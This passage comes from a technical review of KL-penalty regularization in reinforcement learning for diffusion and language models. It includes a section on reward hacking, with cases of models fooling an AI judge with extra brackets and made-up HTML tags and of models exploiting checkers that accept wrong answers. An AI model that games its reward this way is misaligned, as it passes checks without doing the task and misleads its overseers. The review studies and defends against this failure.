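| Velocity penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With distance reward | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With feature reward | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With diversity reward | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

A stronger velocity penalty did not achieve the same result on GenEval. The model reached 0.96 at β = 2, but only 0.95 at β = 3 and 0.94 at β = 4. The added rewards made each training step only 3 to 9 percent slower.

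All the models still lost much of their diversity. The best one on GenEval kept about three quarters of it, and it was trained on a version of the same diversity measure. DFR both compares finished images and uses measures other than KL, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from penalizing the finished images instead of the denoising steps.

### Which steps should the reward train?

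Several recent papers argue against applying the reward equally to every denoising step, but they disagree about which steps to favour. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue for training on the middle steps. In their view, early images are too noisy to tell from the final reward which changes helped, while late changes can do little to raise the reward except by exploiting its flaws. Their method, AdaScope, predicts the finished image at each step. It starts training when the match with the prompt stabilises and stops when the predicted reward levels off. On average, it trained from about step 5 to step 32.

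The table shows the results of adding AdaScope to four existing methods and training Stable Diffusion 1.5 until it reached an aesthetic score of 7. ImageReward is a separate model of human preferences.

| Method | Hours, before → after | Diversity, before → after | ImageReward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 → 5.2 | 0.581 → 0.672 | 0.97 → 1.03 |
| DPOK, with a KL penalty | 14.8 → 7.0 | 0.623 → 0.674 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
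| D3PO | 19.7 → 13.5 | 0.620 → 0.665 | 0.89 → 0.76 |
| TDPO | 9.5 → 4.4 | 0.412 → 0.604 | −0.47 → 0.07 |

Faster batches account for only part of the time saved. DDPO also needed fewer batches with AdaScope, about 117 instead of 162, as estimated from the time per batch. The diversity gains are consistent, but D3PO's images scored lower on the separate measure of quality.

A second paper with the same lead author, *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gives each stage a different objective. Its method, SGPO, rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise. Middle steps get the preference reward plus an exploration bonus. SGPO penalizes late steps for departing from the original model's image for the same prompt, so the anchor also depends on the stage.

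At an aesthetic score of about 6, SGPO's images had a drift of 49.4, compared with 95.2 for DDPO and 63.3 for DPOK. B²-DiffuRL, which concentrates on late steps, came closest to SGPO at 53.3. SGPO had slightly higher diversity than B²-DiffuRL (0.653 against 0.647), but SGPO's aesthetic score was a little lower, which could explain some of the small difference in drift.

In a separate test, adding the late anchor to the other two stages raised the match between image and prompt from 0.241 to 0.244 and the Inception Score, a measure of quality and diversity, from 23.5 to 23.9. When the team added the anchor to the middle stage alone, the match improved but the Inception Score fell slightly. The exact Gaussian penalty already protects late steps most strongly, so a penalty with the proper time weight might provide some of the same benefit.

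*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the reward's weight at early steps. It multiplies the reward by γ^(t−1), where γ is below 1 and t is the number of steps remaining, but leaves the KL penalty at full strength. The penalty is therefore stronger relative to the reward at early steps. With γ = 0.9, for example, it would be about 175 times as strong relative to the reward with 50 steps left as with one.

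In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue for training the early steps because changes there have more influence on the finished picture. They also argue that training only a few steps at a time reduces diversity less than training them all. Their method starts with 5 of the 20 steps and expands to 10, 15 and then all 20. It also abandons unpromising images partway through and branches from promising ones.

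In experiments, updates spread over the whole denoising process changed the finished image more than updates to late steps alone, and gave a higher Inception Score. Training a few steps also made the mapping from noise to images contract less than training every step did, with a difference in log-volume of 1,605 nats (standard error 437).

On unusual prompts such as "a whale riding a bike", iADD raised the prompt-match score from 0.327 to 0.355, while DDPO raised it to 0.342 and B²-DiffuRL to 0.345. iADD's Inception Score fell from 1.351 to 1.324. On a task that rewarded correct perspective, iADD raised the Inception Score from 1.274 to 1.288, while DDPO lowered it to 1.260 and B²-DiffuRL to 1.255. Forty people also chose iADD's images more often than DDPO's or B²-DiffuRL's.

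The experiments are good evidence against leaving the early steps out of training. They don't show that early steps are the best ones to train, because they compared late steps with steps drawn from the whole process. A larger effect on the finished image also isn't necessarily a benefit, since the change can just as easily be drift as improvement.

*E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer noisy steps. When a step adds little noise, the images in a group barely differ, so their rewards are little help in judging which change was better. The method merges several low-noise steps into one noisier step and runs the rest deterministically.

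The choice of reward may explain part of the disagreement. AdaScope and SGPO trained mainly on aesthetics and human preference, which depend partly on finish, while iADD trained on unusual combinations of objects, which depend on layout. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) also links the effect of emphasizing particular steps to the reward and the stage of training. But no one has run these methods with the same rewards and changed only the choice of steps.

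As with tokens, the model's behavior at a denoising step can change even when that step is left out of reward training, so an anchor may still need to cover it.

### Penalizing selected images

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the KL penalty to selected images instead of selected steps. They argue that only images with a misleading reward need the penalty, so they apply it to the roughly 10 percent whose reward looks least trustworthy. To find these, they take each image's rank in the batch under the training reward and subtract its average rank under two other reward models. For example, an image that beats 95 percent of the batch on text accuracy, the training reward, but only 20 and 30 percent on the other two scores gets an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

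GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or enough updates have passed. A bonus increases the advantage of good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with image quality measured by HPSv3, a preference model not used in training.

| Training | Text accuracy | Quality | Diversity | GenEval score | Quality | Diversity |
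|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO nearly matches the reward of training without a penalty and avoids most of the loss in quality. The ordinary penalty gave the best quality but a lower reward, and a comparison at equal reward would be fairer. The row without the diversity bonus combines selective penalties with a changing reference model, so it doesn't show how much either contributes. Each replacement of the reference model also lets the total divergence from the original grow. The selection rule won't detect an exploit that gets high scores from all three reward models.

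Zhu and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each image's penalty by its reward, so an image scoring 0.9 gets nine times the penalty weight of one scoring 0.1. Training can therefore change low-scoring images quickly but has less room to exploit flaws in the reward on high-scoring ones. Unlike GARDO's rule, this one gives a good image and an exploit the same penalty weight if they have the same score.

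With this penalty, Zhu and colleagues reached 0.93 on GenEval and raised the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.44. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached 0.95, but its aesthetic score fell to 5.25. In a separate comparison, varying the penalty sped up training with little visible loss of quality. The full method has several other parts, including a reference model that follows the prompt more strongly, so the main results don't measure the effect of the varying penalty alone.

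Both methods choose which images to penalize. The noise schedule or time weight still determines how each image's weighted penalty is distributed across the denoising steps.

### What carries over to text

Selecting samples by how much their reward can be trusted would also work for text, because it needs only a score for each finished response. Selective penalties for language models can also act on individual tokens. Image generators and language models share the problem of giving one advantage to many steps, and in both, changes spread through shared weights.

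The Gaussian penalty avoids two problems with the token penalty. A trainer can calculate each local shift from the two models' means instead of estimating it from a single sample. The formula also gives the same value in either direction of the KL within a step. However, a loss that treats each step separately still ignores how an early change affects later shifts.

Findings about high-entropy steps in language models don't transfer so easily to denoising steps. The entropy of a token distribution reflects the model's uncertainty, while the entropy of a Gaussian denoising step depends only on the noise that the developer's sampler adds.

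For ordinary text, every token stays in the response, so the path is the output and the total divergence equals the divergence of the output. A reasoning model is closer to an image generator if only its final output matters. The divergence over the whole response, including the reasoning, is then an upper bound on the divergence of the final output, and the KL penalty also discourages changes in the reasoning that leave that output unchanged.

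## Reward hacking with and without a KL penalty

Developers add a KL penalty mainly to prevent reward hacking, yet many have stopped using it. In language models, the penalty has prevented severe hacking in some experiments and had little more effect than stopping training early in others. In one case, it preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed. It is much harder to establish whether the penalty's failures are local.

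### A penalty that acted like early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained other reward models on those labels, and then optimized language models against these imperfect reward models. This let them track both the reward being optimized and the true reward.

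The true score rose at first and then fell as training continued. If d is the square root of the total divergence from the starting model, the true score in reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d ( a − b log d ),

where a and b depend on the reward model. If a is twice b, for example, the true score peaks at 7.4 nats and is back at its starting value at 55 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits preference methods that train no separate reward model.

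Gao and colleagues then varied the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the true score level off earlier but didn't change the true score at any given divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. But it raised the measured reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the measured reward and the true score. This fits the theory, because the penalty discourages divergence that doesn't raise the measured reward, whether or not it raises the true score.

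The test used one size of language model and one size of reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Their training method limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, even when β is zero. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty did, and they did not know why.

They also doubted that KL divergence measures how strongly a method has optimized a model. Picking the best of 1,000 responses produces a divergence of only 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning needs far more for a similar gain in reward. They noted that some changes increase divergence without affecting either reward, while a tiny, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. The second possibility is the concern about local failures, but they did not measure where in the responses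 the changes occurred.

### Why many recipes set β to zero

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as recent models whose developers removed the KL penalty. It lists Kimi K2 among those that kept the penalty for stability, though Moonshot's version compares the model being trained with the one that generated the batch. The 2026 Mellum2 report gives a KL coefficient of zero.

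Developers who drop the KL penalty usually argue that it slows training and may not improve the result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) also cites the argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of thought, where a model may have to move far from its starting behaviour. The finding that, even without a penalty, reward training leaves most tokens nearly unchanged may also reassure developers. These arguments are most convincing when a program scores the answer by comparing it with a known solution. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or a language model judge.

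Setting β to zero is also different from making it very small. Suppose the reference model gives correct answers 30 percent of the time, wrong answers that the checker accepts 10 percent of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. As β approaches zero, the optimal model approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to accepted answers. It would be correct 75 percent of the time and hack 25 percent of the time. At exactly zero, any model whose answers always pass is optimal, including one that only hacks, so the mix of correct answers and hacks depends on how training proceeds.

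### When the reference model's errors are the problem

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied that mix in a network with about 100,000 parameters. The network multiplied two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems, and answered with one of 100 two-digit strings. The setup is small enough to calculate every answer's probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Each problem had its own accepted wrong answer in one version, and all 64 shared the same one in another.

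Before reward training, the network was right 44 percent of the time, and wrong answers made up about 13 percent of its accepted answers, averaged over problems. Reward training without a KL penalty raised accuracy to 97 percent and cut the wrong share of accepted answers to 2.5 percent when problems had separate wrong answers. When all problems shared one wrong answer, accuracy reached 84 percent, and the wrong share ended at 16 percent on average, ranging from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs.

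The difference comes from shared weights. Suppose the checker accepts "07" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63. Each time the network writes "07" on one of those 63, the negative advantage lowers its probability there, and the change spreads to the problem where "07" would pass. If all 64 problems accept "07", they all push it up. In a simplified version of the mathematics, the push on a wrong answer relative to the right one is proportional to

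u − V,

where u is the fraction of problems that accept the wrong answer and V is the current pass rate. At the starting pass rate of about 0.48, this is −0.46 for a wrong answer that passes on one problem and 0.52 for one that passes everywhere. The formula leaves out other influences that are about as large, so it explains the direction better than the size. The team also gave every problem its own copy of the network. Hacking then no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer, which is strong evidence that shared weights caused the difference.

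Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the version with separate wrong answers. Raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The exact optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers, so the penalty brought back the wrong answers that made up 13 percent of those the checker accepted. Even if every answer had passed the checker, accuracy could not have exceeded about 0.87. The gap between 0.87 and 0.821 presumably comes from answers that still failed the checker at this β.

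The team calculated this penalty exactly, over all possible answers, so the loss cannot have come from a noisy estimate or an average that hid a local shift. Without the penalty, training was removing the reference model's errors.

But that benefit is unreliable. At the two highest learning rates with the Adam optimizer, training without a penalty increased the separate wrong answers instead. With GRPO and a shared wrong answer, the hacked share rose by 66 percentage points, and a strong, exact penalty should have prevented most of that rise. So a KL penalty helps when the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach.

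Repairing the checker also helped, but the gain depended on which errors Li and colleagues removed. In a network with both shared and separate errors, removing the shared wrong answer gave 98.7 percent accuracy, while removing an equal number of separate errors gave 90.9 percent. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The researchers planted all these errors themselves and have not yet tested the effect in a real language model.

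### Penalizing steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that developers should steer training towards responses that the reward scores accurately instead of responses close to a reference model. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response, such as odd formatting, greatly changes the score. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes

J − γ ‖∇J‖²,

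where J is the expected measured reward and γ sets the strength of the new term. The trainer computes the reward gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing, and the trainer uses it to steer towards flatter regions. This adds little time, because generating the responses takes far longer than updating the model.

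The experiments compared the method against a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. In the preference experiments, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses against reference responses. The maths experiments used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and either a rule or a small language model checked the answers. The table gives win rates for the preference task and true accuracy for maths, in percent.

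| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Preferences, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Preferences, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths with a rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths with a rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Maths with a judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
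| Maths with a judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The last row is good evidence for both the KL penalty and the alternative to it. Without either, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9 percent, while the penalty kept it at 55.5 percent. In a similar run, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. With the rule-based reward, where there was less to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's.

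Gradient regularization did best in every row, but the maths comparison is slightly tilted in its favour. The team tuned neither β, which they kept at 0.05, nor γ for maths, but they tried a higher learning rate with gradient regularization, which helped. They report no such trial with the KL penalty. They also put the KL term in the loss, where the usual estimate gives the gradient of the opposite KL. In the preference experiments, they tuned both methods and repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average win rates were 32.6 percent with gradient regularization and 30.4 percent with the KL penalty, a much smaller difference than in the judged maths.

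Gradient regularization also prevented a subtler failure on harder competition problems. Without it, accuracy on the most difficult fifth of problem categories fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent between updates 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly. Accuracy on both groups improved with regularization. The unregularized training had raised the average reward partly by concentrating on easy problems, even though the rule checked answers correctly.

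The reward can still be wrong where it is flat, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give the extreme case of a checker that accepts everything. The reward gradient and the correction are then both zero, however many answers are wrong. In one of their small experiments, hacking increased despite gradient regularization.

### Why moving the reference can help

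Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current model at regular intervals, every 200 updates in most of their runs. If training reaches the exact optimum each time, the result after k rounds is

π_k ∝ π_ref exp( k r / β ).

This is also the optimum of a single run with a penalty weight of β/k, so in theory resets should only weaken the penalty.

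On a summarization task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, as judged by a larger reward model used as ground truth. Of three other models, two improved by 8 to 16 points and one fell by half a point. In theory, resets at β = 0.3 should match an ordinary run at β = 0.06 after five rounds. When the two were compared, the measured rewards were similar, but the ground-truth score was significantly higher with resets. Lowering β gradually while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resets did.

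The proposed explanation is that the reward rises quickly in each round and then levels off. If training continues, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the responses the model now writes. The next round starts from this better region, and the new reference keeps the model near it. The measurements fit this explanation, but they show only that these quantities are correlated, not that flatness causes the improvement.

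Resets are hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the true score depends only on total divergence. Resets and a weak fixed penalty both let the model move far from its starting point, but Ackermann and colleagues found no fixed β that worked as well as resets among those they tried. The path a model takes during training can therefore affect how much it hacks, even when the exact optimum is the same.

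### Penalizing shifts in a reward model's latent space

The KL penalty charges for changes in probability, whatever those changes mean. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead penalize responses that look unusual to the reward model. They train the reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, which keeps information about human preferences and discards the rest. They then measure how far a new response's representation s lies from those of the starting model's responses:

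D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where μ is the mean of the starting model's representations and Σ their covariance. The trainer subtracts γD from the reward. The distance takes account of normal variation. If one latent feature usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, and the two are unrelated, a shift of 0.5 adds a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

In tests with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, GPT-4 picked out responses with typical signs of hacking, such as excessive caution, repetition or straying from the question. These responses were clear outliers in the latent space, whereas outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably indicate hacking.

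Miao and colleagues also compared the latent penalty with a KL penalty, using the same reward model for both. On requests for helpful answers, GPT-4 preferred the latent-penalty responses in 51 to 62 percent of comparisons and the KL responses in 13 to 17 percent, with the rest tied. The gap was much smaller on requests that tested harmlessness, where GPT-4 preferred the latent-penalty responses in 30 to 33 percent of comparisons and the KL responses in 24 to 28 percent. The KL penalty did prevent the late decline that appeared when the team trained on an ordinary reward model without a penalty.

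The latent penalty's advantage probably comes mainly from excluding changes that the reward model treats as irrelevant to preferences. Miao and colleagues attribute it to regularizing whole distributions instead of individual tokens, but the token penalties already add up to a divergence between whole distributions. With the latent penalty, a harmless new wording could go unpenalized, while a short phrase that greatly changes the response's latent representation could incur a large penalty even if it adds little divergence. But the latent penalty would miss any exploit that the latent representation doesn't distinguish from normal responses.

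### Which explanation fits which failure?

A model may hack its reward because the reward was flawed, because the KL penalty was too weak everywhere, or because the penalty was too weak at a few decisive tokens. These explanations can overlap, since even a badly placed penalty does little harm if the reward is right. To separate them, researchers can ask which change would fix the failure: a better reward with the same penalty, a stronger penalty everywhere, or a penalty redistributed among tokens with the same total divergence.

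| Experiment | Better reward | Stronger penalty everywhere | Penalty redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' reward models | Higher true scores | Earlier stop on the same curve | Not tested |
| Maths with a judge, 1.5B | 55.5% → 72.4% with a rule and the same β | 1.9% → 55.5% from β = 0 to 0.05 | Not tested |
| Multiplication with separate wrong answers | Gain depends on which errors the repair removes | 97.8% → 82.1% | Not tested |

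In the judged maths experiment, adding the KL penalty prevented a collapse, so the lack of a penalty was clearly part of the problem. Replacing the judge with a rule while keeping β at 0.05 added another 17 points, and the judge's errors best explain that gain. Ackermann and colleagues did not test a higher β in this experiment, so a stronger penalty might also have closed some of that gap.

Raising β can't show whether a penalty was too weak everywhere or only at the decisive token, because a higher β strengthens it at every token. A curve of true score against total divergence has the same limitation. Even if a higher β doesn't help, the penalty could still be in the wrong place, since the stronger penalty may restrict useful changes as much as it restricts the hack.

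Training logs alone can't separate a flawed reward from a correct one. Moya and colleagues prove this by imagining the labels "right" and "wrong" swapped on all accepted answers. The rewards, gradients and KL penalties stay the same, so the logs are identical. But an update that reduces hacking under one set of labels reduces correct answers under the other. A map of local shifts would also be the same in both cases, so it doesn't help. The proof assumes that the checker's verdicts are the only evidence of which answers are right, and someone who reads the answers may well have more.

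They also prove that the KL penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction. Starting from the reference model, with rewards of 0 or 1 and exact gradients, the total divergence K and the change in hacking probability satisfy

K ≤ (1 − p₀)/β and | change in hacking | ≤ √(K/2),

where p₀ is the initial pass rate. If p₀ is 0.4 and β is 2, hacking can change by at most 39 percentage points. At β = 0.1 the limit is above 100 points and so rules out nothing.

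Moya and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to replace a string of digits, using a checker that looked only at the last two. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4 percent of answers passed, but only 2.2 percent were correct. In another run, they audited a random quarter of accepted answers and added a correction that made the hacks they found less likely. They projected the correction so that, to first order, it didn't change the pass rate. Accuracy rose to 95.2 percent. The model, task and checker were the same in both runs, so the main problem was missing information about which accepted answers were correct.

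Heavy-tailed reward errors are also a flaw in the reward, because they can make a KL penalty fail even when no particular token is responsible. The closest evidence for a badly placed penalty comes from UK AISI, where penalizing only the output made the hacking more visible but didn't stop it. A direct test of penalty placement would keep the reward and the total divergence fixed, redistribute the penalty among tokens, and check the answers independently.

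## Loosening or tightening the penalty at chosen tokens

Several training methods already vary the weight of the KL penalty from token to token. They differ most at tokens where the model is uncertain or where one choice decides the outcome. Some remove the penalty there so that the model can learn something new, while others strengthen it to stop the model from going wrong.

### A separate weight for each token

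The general objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] − E[ Σₜ βₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_ref(· | sₜ) ) ],

where βₜ is the penalty weight at position t. If every βₜ has the same value, this is the standard objective. UK AISI's output-only penalty is another special case, with βₜ = 0 on the reasoning tokens.

If βₜ depends only on the text so far, the exact optimum has the same form as before, with each token's log-ratio equal to its soft advantage divided by βₜ. In the earlier example, where the rewarded token has a reference probability of 0.01, the optimal policy gives that token a probability of 7 percent at βₜ = 0.5 and 99.5 percent at βₜ = 0.1. Cutting βₜ fivefold at one position can therefore make a rare token nearly certain, whatever the penalty weights at other positions.

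Separate weights also weaken the guarantee about rare events. The weighted penalty is at least the smallest βₜ times the total divergence, so making a one-in-a-million event certain incurs a penalty of at least 13.8 times the smallest βₜ. If βₜ is zero at a position where the model can bring the event about, the model can make it certain without penalty.

A weight of zero doesn't always free a token completely. The full penalty gradient, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives, takes later log-ratios into account. With separate weights, it multiplies ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) by

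βₜ log ρₜ + βₜ₊₁ log ρₜ₊₁ + … + β_T log ρ_T.

Setting βₜ = 0 removes the KL penalty at token t. If the penalty is part of the reward, training still discourages that token when it leads to text where the model has shifted from the reference model at penalized tokens. A penalty in the loss does not directly discourage it.

### Loosening where the model is uncertain

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model (85 million parameters) from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

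Most failures came from a few tokens where the model had to copy the extra digit. It tended to leave the digit out, as if the number were shorter, and it never recovered from the mistake. The model was also much less certain at these "critical tokens" than elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore set

βₜ = β cₜᵐ, with cₜ = 1 − H( π_ref(· | sₜ) ) / H_max,

where H_max is the highest possible entropy, cₜ is the reference model's certainty and m controls how quickly the penalty falls with uncertainty. For N = 7, certainty at the critical tokens was 0.13 lower than elsewhere, where it was close to 1. The main experiment used m = 150. A token with certainty 0.87 then keeps about a billionth of the penalty, while one with certainty 0.999 keeps 86 percent. In practice, the rule switches the penalty off at the critical tokens.

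On eight-digit additions, the model with the loosened penalty clearly outperformed the one with a uniform penalty. Its probability of making the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the uniform penalty it often fell back to its starting level. Averaged over nine random seeds, the gain was slight for values of m from 10 to 500, and the error margins were wide. Performance dropped sharply at m = 10,000, where even a token with certainty 0.999 keeps only 0.005 percent of its penalty.

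The uniform penalty was a weak baseline because its weight was high, at 5. The model started with 49 percent accuracy on pairs of eight-digit numbers. If the penalty and the reward were on the same scale, the exact optimum at that weight would raise this to only 54 percent, and almost any loosening should help. A comparison with a weaker uniform penalty would show whether it matters which tokens the penalty is loosened on.

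In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule to larger models. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens in each response by the current model's entropy. The 20 percent with the highest entropy get no KL penalty and a clipping limit of 50 percent. The rest get a penalty weight of 0.001 and a clipping limit of 20 percent. The team argues that low-entropy tokens carry facts and basic skills that the model should keep.

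Ranking tokens within each response gives every response some free tokens. With one threshold for a whole batch, as few as 4.34 percent of the tokens in low-entropy responses counted as uncertain.

Archer raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 61.6 to 67.1 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 68.8 to 74.6 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model. But the GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so Archer's was stricter. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.0 percent with GRPO, 26.6 percent with Archer when the KL weight was zero everywhere, and 29.4 percent with Archer when the weight was 0.001 on confident tokens. Most of this gain therefore came from tightening the penalty on confident tokens.

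Raising the clipping limit at uncertain tokens from 20 to 50 percent also improved the same score, from 27.7 to 29.4 percent. Liu and colleagues say that a uniform KL penalty slows learning and lowers final performance, but their test of KL weights varies only the weight on confident tokens, so it doesn't measure the benefit of leaving uncertain tokens free.

A penalty weight of 0.001 is too small to stop a reward that consistently favors a token. With the exact local gradient, the penalty cancels an average advantage of only 0.007 even after the token has become a thousand times as probable. It can still prevent slow drift where the reward doesn't consistently favor any token. Without the penalty, Archer's responses became more repetitive and training became unstable.

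Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, also keep the penalty on confident tokens. But they consider most uncertain tokens filler, so they remove the penalty there to let training get rid of those tokens, whereas Vassoyan and colleagues removed it to let the model explore. Once a response exceeds a length limit, their method sets βₜ to zero on its less confident stretches and adds a term that makes those tokens less likely. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average response shrank from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens, and accuracy went from 61.9 to 62.7 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points of accuracy.

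### Tightening on a few influential tokens

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed KL-Cov in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. The method tries to stop entropy from collapsing during training. It scores each token by

( log π(yₜ | sₜ) − average log π ) × ( Aₜ − average A ),

with averages over the batch. Tokens with high scores contribute most to the fall in entropy. As Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, KL-Cov penalizes only the top 0.02 percent, with a weight of 1. That is 200 tokens in a batch of a million.

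Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 in a response with advantage 3 then scores 0.9, while a token with probability 0.001 in a response with advantage −0.33 scores 2.2. Log-probabilities can be far below the average but at most 0.3 above it, so the highest scores tend to go to improbable tokens in poor responses. With these numbers, KL-Cov mainly makes improbable tokens disappear more slowly.

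KL-Cov also measures divergence from the model that generated the batch, not from the frozen reference model. Like clipping, it can therefore slow the loss of variety but doesn't pull the model back to its original behaviour.

KL-Cov's benefit varies greatly between reruns by other teams. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), KL-Cov and a plain entropy bonus both reached an average maths accuracy of 44.5 percent, compared with 44.2 percent for Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), KL-Cov had the best average at 7 billion parameters but not at 3 billion, and keeping entropy higher did not reliably improve accuracy.

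*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combines the entropy and covariance rules in a method called SENT. SENT applies no KL penalty to the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens. It gives the rest a weight of 0.5, or 2 if their covariance score is among the highest. Like Archer, it penalizes divergence from the reference model, but its weight of 0.5 is 500 times the weight Archer gives confident tokens. Cao and colleagues want to keep the model from becoming too certain, while Archer's designers want to preserve its knowledge.

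SENT also orders the training questions from easy to hard. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts per question.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 35.4 |
| KL-Cov | 41.0 |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 42.1 |
| Penalty on confident tokens only | 42.3 |
| Penalty on confident tokens, stronger at high covariance | 43.3 |
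| Full SENT | 43.8 |

GRPO made the model worse than before training, so part of every gain over GRPO comes from avoiding that damage. Reordering the questions helped almost as much as penalizing confident tokens, and combining the two added little. The extra weight on high-covariance tokens added about one point.

### Tightening on important or safety-related tokens

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* for a stricter penalty on the tokens that matter most. Because these tokens dominate the reward, the team expects them to be the most vulnerable to reward hacking.

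Their method, AttentionPO, asks the starting model which of two responses is better and records how much attention its verdict pays to each token. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The team averages the results over both orders of the responses and uses them as weights aₜ that add up to one. The objective is

E[ r(x, y) − β |y| Σₜ aₜ log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ) ],

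where |y| is the length of the response. The factor |y| keeps the total weight the same as in ordinary DPO, so the method redistributes the penalty without making it weaker or stronger overall. Words such as "yes", "no", "true" and "doesn't" received some of the highest weights.

However, DPO has no separate reward term, so the same weight multiplies both the push on a token and the restraint on it. Suppose one token has ten times the average weight. Its gradient starts ten times as large, but its log-probability has to change only a tenth as much to contribute the same amount to the preference score. If a token of average weight would have to become 22,000 times as probable, this one would have to become only 2.7 times as probable.

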